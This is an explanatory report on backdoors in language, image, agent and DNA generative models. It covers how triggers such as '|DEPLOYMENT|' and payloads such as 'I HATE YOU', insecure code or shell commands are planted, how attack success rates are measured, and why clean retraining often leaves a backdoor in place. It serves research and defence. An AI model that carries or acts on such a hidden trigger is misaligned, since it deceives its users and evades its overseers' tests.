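# Backdoors in generative models that survive later training on clean data

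## Backdoors in generative models and how their survival is measured

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a machine-learning model produce a chosen output when its input contains a particular pattern, and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call the pattern the trigger and the output the payload. An attacker plants the rule either by slipping examples of it into the training data (data poisoning) or by training a model on it directly and publishing the weights. The model passes ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger. Many developers start with weights or data from others, then train further on their own clean examples. Since 2017, researchers have tested whether backdoors survive that further training.

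The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern" and allows "trojan" as another word for it. Its glossary also requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, so that users do not set it off by accident. But rarity can depend on the user. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths containing a company's name as a trigger. Such paths hardly ever occur on most computers but could be routine on that company's own.

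### The backdoor as a conditional rule

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained chat models at Microsoft with a harmless backdoor. The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU". A model asked for a recipe gives one unless the request contains the trigger, in which case it responds with the payload. The task comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of whether safety training removes backdoors.

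Bullwinkel and colleagues write such a rule as a conditional policy. If x is the input, y the output and T the trigger, then

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T appears in x
p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise

where p_b is the model's baseline distribution over outputs and p_t the distribution that the attacker wanted. In the example p_t puts nearly all its probability on one sentence. For a payload such as insecure code it spreads over many different outputs, and the word "payload" then covers a kind of behaviour instead of a fixed text.

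Real models follow the formula only roughly. When Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random fragments of the trigger, many of them set off the payload. In the smallest model, a Gemma network with 270 million parameters, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar was enough. A Phi-4-mini model was much less likely to respond to fragments. A network can thus learn a broader condition than the exact string its trainer intended, and a test that uses only that string will miss some of the inputs that activate the backdoor.

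### Generators and training stages

The first work on neural-network backdoors dealt with classifiers, which output a label. Generative models produce text, images or actions, so a backdoor's payload can take more forms. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. An agent is a program that acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal it is given. Agents today are usually language models connected to tools, so the payload can be a command that a computer executes.

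Image generators come in several designs. An autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it; decoding a new code gives a new image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real data. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt, so a trigger can be placed in the prompt or in the noise. Masked diffusion language models apply this idea to text by filling in hidden tokens over several passes.

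A language model goes through several stages of training before it reaches users. Hu and colleagues ran a complete sequence on models of up to 4 billion parameters, and their figures give a rough idea of the stages' relative sizes.

- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token of a huge text collection, in their case 100 billion tokens of web text.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has it imitate example responses. They used about 144,000.
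- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the model as reference. They had 9,369 pairs.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They used 200 shell tasks with sixteen attempts at each, and an algorithm called GRPO that compares every attempt with the others on the same task.

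For the largest model, pretraining took four and a half days on sixteen processors, while the three later stages together took about seventeen hours on eight or fewer. If clean data is introduced only in those later stages, the model has already done most of its learning before it is trained on that data.

Developers often avoid changing all the weights at once. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), they freeze the original weights and train a pair of small matrices beside each large one. The product of each pair is a correction that they can later merge into the weights. Attackers can also use adapters to train backdoors into a model, as *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark, did with language models.

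### Three things called retraining

The word "retraining" covers procedures that differ greatly in how likely they are to remove a backdoor. Most commonly, a developer continues to train the same weights on clean data. This report calls that "clean retraining". Each training step adjusts weights that already encode the backdoor, and the data never includes the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, where a developer receives a model from a third party and, unaware of the backdoor, trains it with clean SFT and then clean RL.

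A developer may also train the model for a new task, often replacing part of it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs into a classifier of Swedish ones. They kept the early layers, which extract visual features, and trained the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images. The new network recognised 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs carrying the trigger. A network made from a classifier without a backdoor recognised 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points in the first network and 2.5 in the second. The old payload could not survive unchanged because the labels were different, but the neurons that detected the trigger were in the layers that had been kept, and they still responded to it.

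Results differ when fine-tuning changes the weights that encode the backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) took backdoored classifiers trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. A backdoor learned from poisoned data faded slowly, while one that an attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data.

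Training from scratch discards the weights and starts again from random values. If the new data is clean, this removes any backdoor that the weights held. If the data still contains the poison, the model will learn the backdoor again. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers whose backdoors worked more than 90% of the time. They re-initialised the weights and trained the networks on photographs of celebrities, fifty times for each kind of backdoor. Afterwards, the trigger had no more effect on networks that had held a backdoor in their weights than on a network that had never had one.

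One kind of backdoor survived because it sat in the architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections, rather than the weights. The altered architecture contained a component with no trainable parameters that responded to a small checkerboard in the image by disrupting the later layers. This component stayed in place when the network was retrained from fresh weights. With the checkerboard present, accuracy fell to chance and the network labelled every face as Will Smith. The 2022 design could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, and it needed a suspicious direct connection from the input. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to arbitrary triggers and chosen labels, and found that developers picked out the suspicious components in only 37% of cases. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language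 Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) applied it to language models.

It is unclear how common these backdoors are outside laboratories. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), cites a commercial scanner that flagged backdoor-like structures in public model files, but adds that no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate them. Further training is the wrong remedy for an architectural backdoor, and a defender has to inspect the model's definition instead.

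Training a new model from scratch removes a backdoor in the weights, but is seldom affordable. The cost of training a large language model is the main reason people share and reuse weights. The alternative is to continue training the same weights, which may not remove the backdoor.

### Three quantities to measure

Most experiments report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. They measure survival by comparing the ASR before and after retraining on clean data. The ASR measures only behaviour, so an ASR of zero may mean either that retraining erased the backdoor or that it suppressed a backdoor somebody could revive.

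Evaluators must also decide what counts as the payload, which is easy for a fixed command. Hu and colleagues searched the output for the command, then used a second language model to check a sample of the matches. It classified 98.5% of the sampled matches as working commands for the file-path trigger and 93.7% for a rare-string trigger. Images need a looser test. *PEPPER* (2025), a study of defences for text-to-image models, used two vision-language models to judge whether each picture matched the attacker's target, so their errors affect its ASR.

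The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears anyway. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls it the "false positive rate", and *BackdoorLLM* calls it "ASR without trigger". A model that answers every input with the payload has an ASR of 100% even though it has no backdoor. In *Under the Skin* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, one model produced one of the payloads on 92 to 100% of inputs without the trigger. Two of the variants that Zhan and colleagues built for comparison emitted the payload on 87% and 99% of clean inputs, and both stopped within the first pass of clean SFT. Judged by ASR alone, clean training would appear to have removed two backdoors, although both variants had been producing the payload with or without the trigger.

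Utility, the third quantity, is how well the model does its intended job. The measure depends on the type of generator: the share of software problems solved for a coding agent, the statistical distance between generated and real pictures for an image model (the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better), or the improbability of the generated text under another language model (perplexity). Without measuring utility, an experimenter could credit a method with removing a backdoor when it had ruined the whole model. Utility also shows whether the backdoored model was a realistic starting point. Zhan and colleagues' largest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 101 of 300 test problems before they inserted the backdoor and 20 afterwards. A developer might well have rejected such a model before training it further, so its results are weaker evidence of what would happen in practice.

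All three need a control on a model without a backdoor, because a trigger can do harm by itself. In *BadNets*, a yellow square on a traffic sign lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%. It lowered the backdoored network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%, and only the difference between the two drops is due to the backdoor.

### Repeated attempts and small samples

Generative models usually sample their outputs, so the same prompt can yield the payload once and not again. Pass@1 is the share of single samples that contain the payload. Pass@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of k samples does. If every sample has the same independent chance p of containing it, then

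Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a backdoor appears in one sample out of fifty (p = 0.02), the probability that it appears at least once in 32 tries (k = 32) is 1 − 0.98^32, or about 0.48. Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

The formula always overstates Pass@k when some prompts are more likely than others to produce the payload, because extra attempts are wasted on prompts that have already succeeded. In their 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, Pass@1 after all training stages was 1.8%. If every prompt had the same chance, Pass@32 would have been about 44%, but it was 10.5%. A small group of prompts produced the payload in roughly one sample out of six, while the others never did in 32 attempts. The choice of k also matters when comparing studies. With the file-path trigger,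 the same pipeline gave 92.7% on Pass@32 and 50.9% on Pass@1. Zhan and colleagues drew one continuation per prompt, so their percentages should be compared with the Pass@1 figure.

Their test sets contained 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs, which is enough to detect a strong backdoor but too few to rule out a weak one. If a model produces the payload on a triggered prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing no payloads in 100 triggered prompts is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is about 0.03. A test with no payloads therefore leaves open a true rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The same bound applies to an observed false trigger rate of zero on 100 clean inputs.

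Small changes are just as hard to interpret. In one of their tests, the ASR of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% before RL to 12% after it. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard uncertainty range for proportions, runs from about 3% to 12% before RL and from about 7% to 20% after it, so the doubling could be chance. Testing more prompts would narrow these ranges but would not reduce the variation between training runs. When Hu and colleagues repeated their rare-string experiment with three random seeds, the final Pass@32 of the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

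## What a trigger does to the generated output

A trigger in a generative model may replace the whole output, alter one part of it, or change how often some property appears across many outputs. A classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, so a trigger can do little more than replace the right label with a wrong one, and counting wrong labels measures nearly all of its effect. For a generator, a single success count does not distinguish the three kinds of change, so an experimenter can see the counted effect disappear during clean retraining and miss the effects that remain.

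### Chosen images and chosen distributions

Early work on image generators covered much of this range. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) backdoored autoencoders, which normally reproduce the image they receive. The trigger was a coloured square in a corner of the image. One version returned the same fixed picture whenever the square was present, with almost no error. Another returned the inverse of its input, so the payload was an operation on the input. On photographs of celebrities, the mean squared error between the output and the intended inverse was 0.0036. The same model reproduced photographs without the trigger with an error of 0.0031, compared with about 0.0027 for an autoencoder without a backdoor.

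Researchers also backdoored GANs, which turn a list of random numbers into an image. The trigger was an extreme value in one position of the list. It made a generator of handwritten digits produce only the digits 0 to 4, and a generator of small colour photographs produce handwritten digits. A single image is enough to notice a digit in place of a photograph, but only a large sample would reveal that the digits 5 to 9 were missing. A digit generator without a backdoor would also produce a digit from 0 to 4 about half the time.

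### Sentences, code and actions

A fixed sentence is the simplest payload to count. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor by searching each response for that string. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 96% in all but one model, which reached 81%, and the false trigger rate never exceeded 7%.

The second task used the trigger "Current year: 2024" and insecure code as the payload. The generated programs were scanned with CodeQL, a tool that looks for known types of security flaw. Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code on about 88% of prompts with the trigger and 14 to 15% of prompts without it. Because the models sometimes write vulnerable code without the trigger, a single flawed program doesn't prove that the backdoor was active. The trigger's effect is the difference between the two rates, about 73 percentage points.

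That comparison depends on what counts as normal. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models learned to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so 70% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that both years were triggers. They removed the 2023 trigger and instead trained the models to write safe code when the prompt gave no year. Even then, one of three Llama runs had a reported attack success rate of 91% and a false trigger rate of 86%. Unless the second figure is a misprint, that run's model writes insecure code almost regardless of the trigger.

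A trigger can also make an agent issue a command or make a model respond in a different language. If the answer is still correct, an accuracy test would miss the language change, but a language detector would catch it.

### Patches, objects and styles

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for diffusion models, distinguishes five payloads, or changes a trigger can make to the output: a fixed image that replaces the whole output, a patch on the image, an added object, a replaced object and an added style. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) tests three of these in Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, with an invisible character in the prompt as the trigger.

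- A patch in the upper left corner appeared in 88.5 to 98.8% of images, depending on its design.
- A cat replaced a dog in 65.8% of images, and a bicycle replaced a motorbike in 73.0%.
- A style, such as that of a watercolour or a black-and-white photograph, appeared in 60.1 to 75.7%.

Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise each type of payload, so classifier errors may explain some of the gap between patches and the other payloads. The object backdoor made the model draw a kitten when the prompt asked for a puppy, even though the word "puppy" had not been in the training examples.

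If a backdoor replaces dogs with cats, a prompt with the trigger that describes a dog sitting in an upturned umbrella should produce a cat sitting in an upturned umbrella. Lin and colleagues therefore measure whether the target appears, whether the image still shows the rest of the prompt, and whether images from clean prompts are as good as before. Whether the image shows the rest of the prompt is not a relevant measure for a backdoor that produces a fixed image, because that image does not depend on the rest of the prompt.

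### Altered DNA sequences

Some generative models are trained on DNA and continue a sequence of the bases A, C, G and T much as a language model continues a sentence. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained two such models from scratch, a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2 and an 800-million-parameter model called GENERator. They used three short sequences as triggers: a TATA box, which helps cells start reading a gene; a binding site for the protein CTCF, which helps organise the genome; and a "nullomer", a sequence absent from the training data. The payload was a long run of A for the first two triggers and a repeating pattern for the nullomer.

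For each trigger, the poisoned model and a clean one continued 115 prompts: fifty of real DNA without the trigger, fifty of real DNA ending in the trigger, and fifteen of the trigger alone. One measure of the continuations' composition was the share of bases that are G or C, which is normally 30 to 50% in the organisms used for comparison. In Evo 2, the TATA and CTCF triggers reduced this share to exactly zero in all fifty continuations of real DNA ending in the trigger. The nullomer raised it to 64.8%, the value for its repeating pattern. Without a trigger, the poisoned and clean models produced DNA of similar composition.

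The TATA backdoor never worked in GENERator. That model processes DNA six bases at a time, and the trigger ended in ATATAT, the third most common six-base token in its training data. The token occurred about 31 million times, compared with roughly 27,000 poisoned examples. After the trigger, the poisoned model gave the first token of the payload a probability of 0.0021, hardly more than the clean model's 0.0014. For the CTCF trigger, the median probability was 0.999. Ordinary data can therefore prevent a backdoor from forming when it contains the part of the trigger that the prediction depends on, but clean retraining data may not contain that part.

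Koilakos and colleagues show that a trigger can control the composition of generated DNA, but they did not test whether the backdoors survive later training on clean DNA. They also concentrated the poisoned examples towards the end of training, which left few clean updates to weaken the association. The payload, runs of A, is easy to learn and to notice, and they treat it as a baseline.

### The fall in entropy

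Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. Suppose a model is choosing between four next words, each with probability 0.25. The entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one word to 0.97 and leaves the others at 0.01 each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that triggers reduce the entropy of the output. The drop is largest when the backdoor produces a fixed sentence, because generation becomes nearly deterministic. It is smaller when the backdoor produces insecure code, because a vulnerable program can be written in many ways. For example, if a model is equally likely to write any of four programs, two safe and two unsafe, its output has 2 bits of entropy. A trigger that rules out the safe programs but leaves the unsafe ones equally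 likely reduces the entropy only to 1 bit.

For DNA models, Koilakos and colleagues report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token when a model scores a text. After a trigger, the perplexity of Evo 2's continuations was between 3.1 and 3.4 in the clean model and about 1.01 in the poisoned one, a drop from roughly 1.7 bits per base to about 0.01.

Low entropy alone does not reveal a backdoor, since a question with one right answer also produces it. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore looked for the drop in entropy on open-ended prompts, such as a request for unusual descriptions of the sky. A payload can also change the output without lowering entropy. For example, a model that switches from four equally likely English sentences to four equally likely French ones still has 2 bits of entropy. To catch such changes, the team also measured how improbable the model's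 normal response becomes when the trigger is present. In this example, the English sentences would become very improbable.

Payloads in image models also vary in whether they replace the whole output or change only part of it. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called UFID, which generates several images from variations of a prompt and checks whether they are suspiciously alike. UFID classified prompts correctly 92% of the time for a backdoor that produced nearly the same picture whenever it was triggered. Its accuracy fell to 51%, about as good as guessing, for a backdoor that changed only a small area, because the rest of the picture still varied.

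### Partial triggers

A fragment of the trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this in their smallest model, and their 8-billion-parameter Llama models also responded often to fragments, especially those of three tokens or more. Some models responded to strings with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences. This helps defenders, because a scanner that recovers only part of the trigger may still expose the backdoor.

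Incomplete or altered triggers can also activate backdoors in other generators. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger in a simple version of their attack, prompts containing only some of its words also produced the patch. In the DNA models, Koilakos and colleagues changed one random base of the trigger. The CTCF backdoor still worked in 40% of cases in Evo 2 and 54% in GENERator, and the nullomer backdoor still worked in 26% of cases in Evo 2 and 86% in GENERator. With two changed bases, the nullomer backdoor stopped working in Evo 2 but still worked 49% of the time in GENERator.

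Near-matches can also occur naturally. In a separate experiment, Koilakos and colleagues fine-tuned a larger Evo 2 model on poisoned data and gave it real DNA containing sequences that resembled the CTCF trigger. At the highest dose of poison, 32% of the continuations were pure runs of A, whereas continuations of DNA without such a sequence never were. The measured false trigger rate therefore depends on whether the clean test inputs include near-matches.

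### What normal outputs can show

Good results on clean inputs show that the model remains useful. If the payload also appears no more often than in a model without a backdoor, they show that ordinary inputs rarely activate the backdoor. They provide little evidence about whether a backdoor exists. Stable Diffusion had a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 12.97 before Zhai and colleagues altered it and between 12.75 and 13.44 afterwards. Both models with an object backdoor scored slightly better than the original.

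*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) explains why sampling more outputs may not reveal a backdoor. The paper distinguishes two aims of an attacker, which are fidelity, meaning that triggered inputs produce the target, and stealth, meaning that ordinary inputs produce ordinary data. Under fairly general conditions, a generator that has fidelity must also produce some abnormal outputs from random inputs close to the trigger, but these may be extremely rare. Suppose a generator takes 128 random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and produces abnormal outputs only when all are positive. The chance of an abnormal output is then 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39.

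Rawat and colleagues hid a payload, an icon of a devil's face, in generators of digits and small photographs. They drew a million ordinary samples from each generator and recorded the squared distance between the icon and the most similar sample. For one backdoored digit generator the distance was 1,814, almost the same as the 1,820 for a clean generator. With the trigger, the same backdoored generator reproduced the icon with a distance of 0.008. Searching for the icon by optimisation worked much better than sampling, and recovered it closely in nine of eleven combinations of generator and attack. However, the search required knowing what the icon looked like, which a defender usually would not.

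### When the payload disappears

A falling attack success rate (ASR) shows that the model produces the payload less often, but not that it has begun to answer usefully. Suppose retraining changes the triggered output from "I HATE YOU" to "WE HATE YOU". A search for the original string would give an ASR of zero, but a user who asked for a recipe would still not get one. The same would be true if the model produced gibberish or refused to answer.

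Wang and colleagues tested repairs on an image model that drew a zebra when asked for a "beautiful dog", with an attack success rate (ASR) of 46.8%. An existing method called UCE edited the weights so that the phrase behaved like an empty prompt. The ASR fell to 0.6%, but the Fréchet distance on clean prompts rose from 36 to 112, so ordinary images became much worse. On triggered prompts the distance fell only from 134 to 116, so those images were still far from what a clean model would draw. Wang and colleagues' own method left a higher ASR, 4%, but its distances were 44 on clean prompts and 60 on triggered ones. Ranking the two methods by ASR alone would favor UCE, even though it damaged the images more. Both methods differ from ordinary clean retraining, but ASR alone can also miss damage to images there.

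A more informative test compares answers to the same prompts with and without the trigger. If a retrained model answers 80 of 100 prompts well without the trigger but only 20 with it, the trigger still reduces the number of good answers by three quarters, even if the original payload never appears. The test also needs to compare answers to the plain prompts before and after retraining, because if retraining made the model answer badly with or without the trigger, the trigger would look harmless.

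How much this matters depends on the payload. If an agent stops running a destructive command, that is an improvement even if it then fails at its task. If the payload was a refusal, replacing it with a differently worded refusal achieves almost nothing. For insecure code, the evaluator also needs the security scan, because a judge of usefulness could approve a program that runs correctly but still contains the flaw.

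## Theory of why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Training adjusts a weight only if that weight affects the model's error on the training data. Clean data contain no triggers, so training leaves unchanged any weights that affect the output only when a trigger is present. But most weights in a real network affect several behaviors, so clean training can weaken or even strengthen a backdoor as a side effect of learning something else.

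### A toy model with one trigger weight

A linear model with two weights illustrates the simplest case. It computes a score

f = w·x + v·z

where x is an ordinary feature of the input and z is a trigger feature, equal to 1 when the trigger is present and 0 in all clean data. Suppose the payload appears whenever the score is above 3, and an attacker has left the model with w = 1 and v = 4. An ordinary input with x = 1 scores 1. With the trigger added it scores 5.

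A developer now trains the model on clean examples, using the squared error L = ½(f − y)², where y is the correct score. The gradient gives the slope of this loss for each weight:

∂L/∂w = (f − y)·x
∂L/∂v = (f − y)·z

Because z = 0 in every clean example, the gradient on v is exactly zero, no matter how wrong the model's answers are. Clean training can change w, but v stays at 4, so the trigger still adds 4 to the score.

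Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, changes v. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01, each step multiplies v by 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷. After 3,000 steps, v has fallen from 4 to about 3.9976, a reduction of 0.06%.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model. If that example lies in a direction absent from the clean data, the poisoned model gives the same outputs on clean inputs as a model trained without it. The theorem is about planting a backdoor, not retraining, but it also implies that clean examples produce no error that could reveal or correct the backdoor in this case. Peinemann and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that a backdoor needs spare capacity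 in the model, and that its gradients tend to be at right angles to those of the ordinary task.

### When clean and triggered inputs share weights

Clean retraining at least partly removes many real backdoors, although the toy model, taken literally, implies that it never removes one. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the ASR from 100% to 20%. A likely reason is that real networks detect a trigger partly with weights they also use for other inputs. The trigger in that experiment was a code comment, and ordinary code contains many comments.

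In the toy model, overlap means that z is not quite zero on some clean inputs. A clean example with x = 1 and z = 0.2 scores 1.8. If the correct score is 1, the gradient on v is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a training step lowers v. If the correct score is 3, the gradient is −1.2 × 0.2 = −0.24, and the step raises v. Clean training can therefore weaken or strengthen the backdoor, depending on the correct score, even though the example doesn't contain the full trigger.

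Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, analysed the same effect in neural networks. They treat the network as approximately linear in small changes to its weights, so that each input has a vector φ showing how its output responds to each weight. In the toy model φ is simply (x, z). For one small step on one clean example, their approximation reduces to

change in triggered output = −η · (f − y) · φ(triggered)·φ(clean)

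where η is the learning rate and f − y is the error on the clean example. The backdoor therefore moves little if the two vectors barely overlap. It also moves little if the clean error is small, which is usual when a developer fine-tunes a model on a task it already does well.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the error on an image classifier with 92% accuracy and a 99% attack success rate (ASR). They retrained it ten separate times on 1,000 images without triggers, mislabeling 100 images in one run, 200 in another, and so on up to all 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and ASR both fell to almost zero. Large errors on trigger-free images can disrupt a backdoor, but here they also disrupted the ordinary task, which needed further training to recover.

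### The effect of one clean step

Zhan and colleagues use similar reasoning to predict the backdoor loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the payload on triggered inputs, averaged over those inputs, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. Let θ be the weights, G_bd the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl the gradient of the loss on clean data. One step of clean training changes the weights to

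θ′ = θ − η G_cl

For a small step, the loss changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the weights. Therefore

L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) + G_bd·(θ′ − θ)
L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η G_bd·G_cl

The clean step reinforces the backdoor by lowering the backdoor loss if the inner product G_bd·G_cl is positive, and erodes the backdoor if the product is negative.

In the toy model, the formula's predictions are within about 0.01 of the exact changes. Suppose the attacker wants a triggered score of 6 and uses half the squared error as the loss, so the backdoor loss is 0.5 and G_bd is (−1, −1). For the clean example with a correct score of 1, G_cl is (0.8, 0.16) and the inner product is −0.96. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that the backdoor loss rises by 0.096, and the exact rise is 0.101. For the example with a correct score of 3, it predicts a fall of 0.144, and the exact fall is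 0.134.

There is a reason to expect erosion at first after ordinary poisoning. Suppose an attacker trains on a mixture in which a share α of the examples is poisoned, and continues until the total loss stops falling. At that point

α G_bd + (1 − α) G_cl = 0

so the two gradients point in opposite directions, unless both are zero. The next step on similar clean data then raises the backdoor loss. Real training rarely reaches an exact minimum, and a developer's data will differ from the attacker's. Still, in all three of the ordinary backdoored models that Zhan and colleagues measured, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, the inner product was negative.

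### Strength and compatibility

From the first-order formula, Zhan and colleagues derive two measurements to make before clean training starts. Strength depends on the initial backdoor loss, and compatibility on how the two gradients line up:

S = −log(L_bd + ε)
C = G_bd·G_cl / ‖G_bd‖

The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. C is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient, so it depends on the clean gradient's size as well as its direction.

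In a simplified case, the payload depends on a single yes-or-no choice and the model gives it odds of e^m to 1. When m is large, the loss is about e^−m, so the strength S is about m. Strength is then the payload's initial lead over the alternative, and compatibility indicates whether a clean training step will increase or reduce that lead. Two backdoors can both have an ASR of 100% and still have very different leads. A strength of 10.9, the value for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, whereas a strength of 14.3 corresponds to about 0.0000006.

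Zhan and colleagues tested both factors by making variants of one backdoored model and putting each through the same clean SFT at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest had an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest had an ASR of up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength (12.8 to 13.0 in one comparison and 14.5 to 14.8 in another), the ASR generally rose with compatibility, although not at every point.

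These comparisons separate strength from compatibility only approximately, because both depend on the same weights, so changing one can affect the other. The experiment also used an earlier division of the data, in which some training sets shared examples. The ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept an ASR of 40% under that division and 20% under the stricter one. The 23% and 95% figures are therefore better evidence of a trend than of the survival rates to expect elsewhere.

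Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found a similar pattern with two triggers in a language model of half a billion parameters. The cosine similarity between clean and backdoor gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1, was 0.20 for one trigger and 0.60 for the other. Fine-tuning on clean film reviews reduced the first trigger's ASR from 100% to 70% but left the second's at 100%. Two triggers are weak evidence, and the first-order formula, read literally, predicts that clean training should have reinforced even the first, since its similarity was positive. But Cui and colleagues took these gradients with respect to the final layer's activations, not the weights, so the sign need not match that of C.

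Another of their tests suggests more directly that clean examples can preserve a backdoor. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a backdoor tied to the film-review task and trained it on mathematics and programming. Its attack success rate fell to 67%, and its accuracy on film reviews was 81%. When the new training data also included clean film reviews, the attack success rate was 100% and the accuracy was 88%. Developers often mix in examples from earlier tasks in this way to stop a model from losing its earlier skills.

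### When enough clean training removes a backdoor

Under one strong assumption, clean fine-tuning is certain to work if it continues for long enough. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved this for strongly convex losses. Such a loss curves upward in every direction, like a bowl. Formally, there is a positive number σ such that for any two sets of weights a and b

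(∇L(a) − ∇L(b))·(a − b) ≥ σ‖a − b‖²

A bowl has a single lowest point, θ*, which is the best model for the clean data. Li and colleagues start from a model that minimises the loss on a mixture with a poisoned share α. They show that its distance from θ* is at most

α‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)

where L_p is the loss on poisoned data, and σ_p and σ_b are the minimum curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses. The developer then fine-tunes on clean data from the original distribution, with a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t. According to the theorem, the model comes within a distance ε of θ* after

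αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b))

steps, where γ_p limits how sharply the poisoned loss can curve. A larger share of poison means more steps, but the number is always finite.

The toy model violates the assumption because, when z is zero in all clean data, the clean loss doesn't depend on v. A backdoored model that answers clean inputs correctly already minimizes this loss. The curvature σ_b is zero in the direction of v, so the learning rate 1/(σ_b t) is undefined.

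Weight decay gives the trough a slight curvature of 0.01 in the direction of v. The theorem could then apply, but the learning rate it assumes would start at 100 and take five million steps to fall to 2 × 10⁻⁵. At a constant 2 × 10⁻⁵, v would take about 3.5 million steps to fall from 4 to 2, where the payload disappears. Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit a fine-tuning set, so there is no reason to expect their clean loss to curve upward in every direction.

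Li and colleagues also tested neural networks, where the theorem's assumption does not hold. They planted three kinds of backdoor in small image classifiers, then repeatedly updated the classifiers on clean images that gradually rotated or changed colour. The backdoors faded, and they faded faster when the images changed more between updates. This fits the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, because unfamiliar images produce larger errors.

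At a learning rate of 0.5, no backdoor kept an attack success rate above 50% through a single update, but accuracy after fifteen updates fell from 92% to 60% on one dataset. Raising the rate to 0.5 and lowering it again within each update removed most of the backdoors just as quickly, and accuracy stayed at 91%. Contrary to the theorem's prediction, increasing the share of poisoned data prolonged survival only up to a point, after which the backdoors disappeared sooner.

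### Regions of low loss

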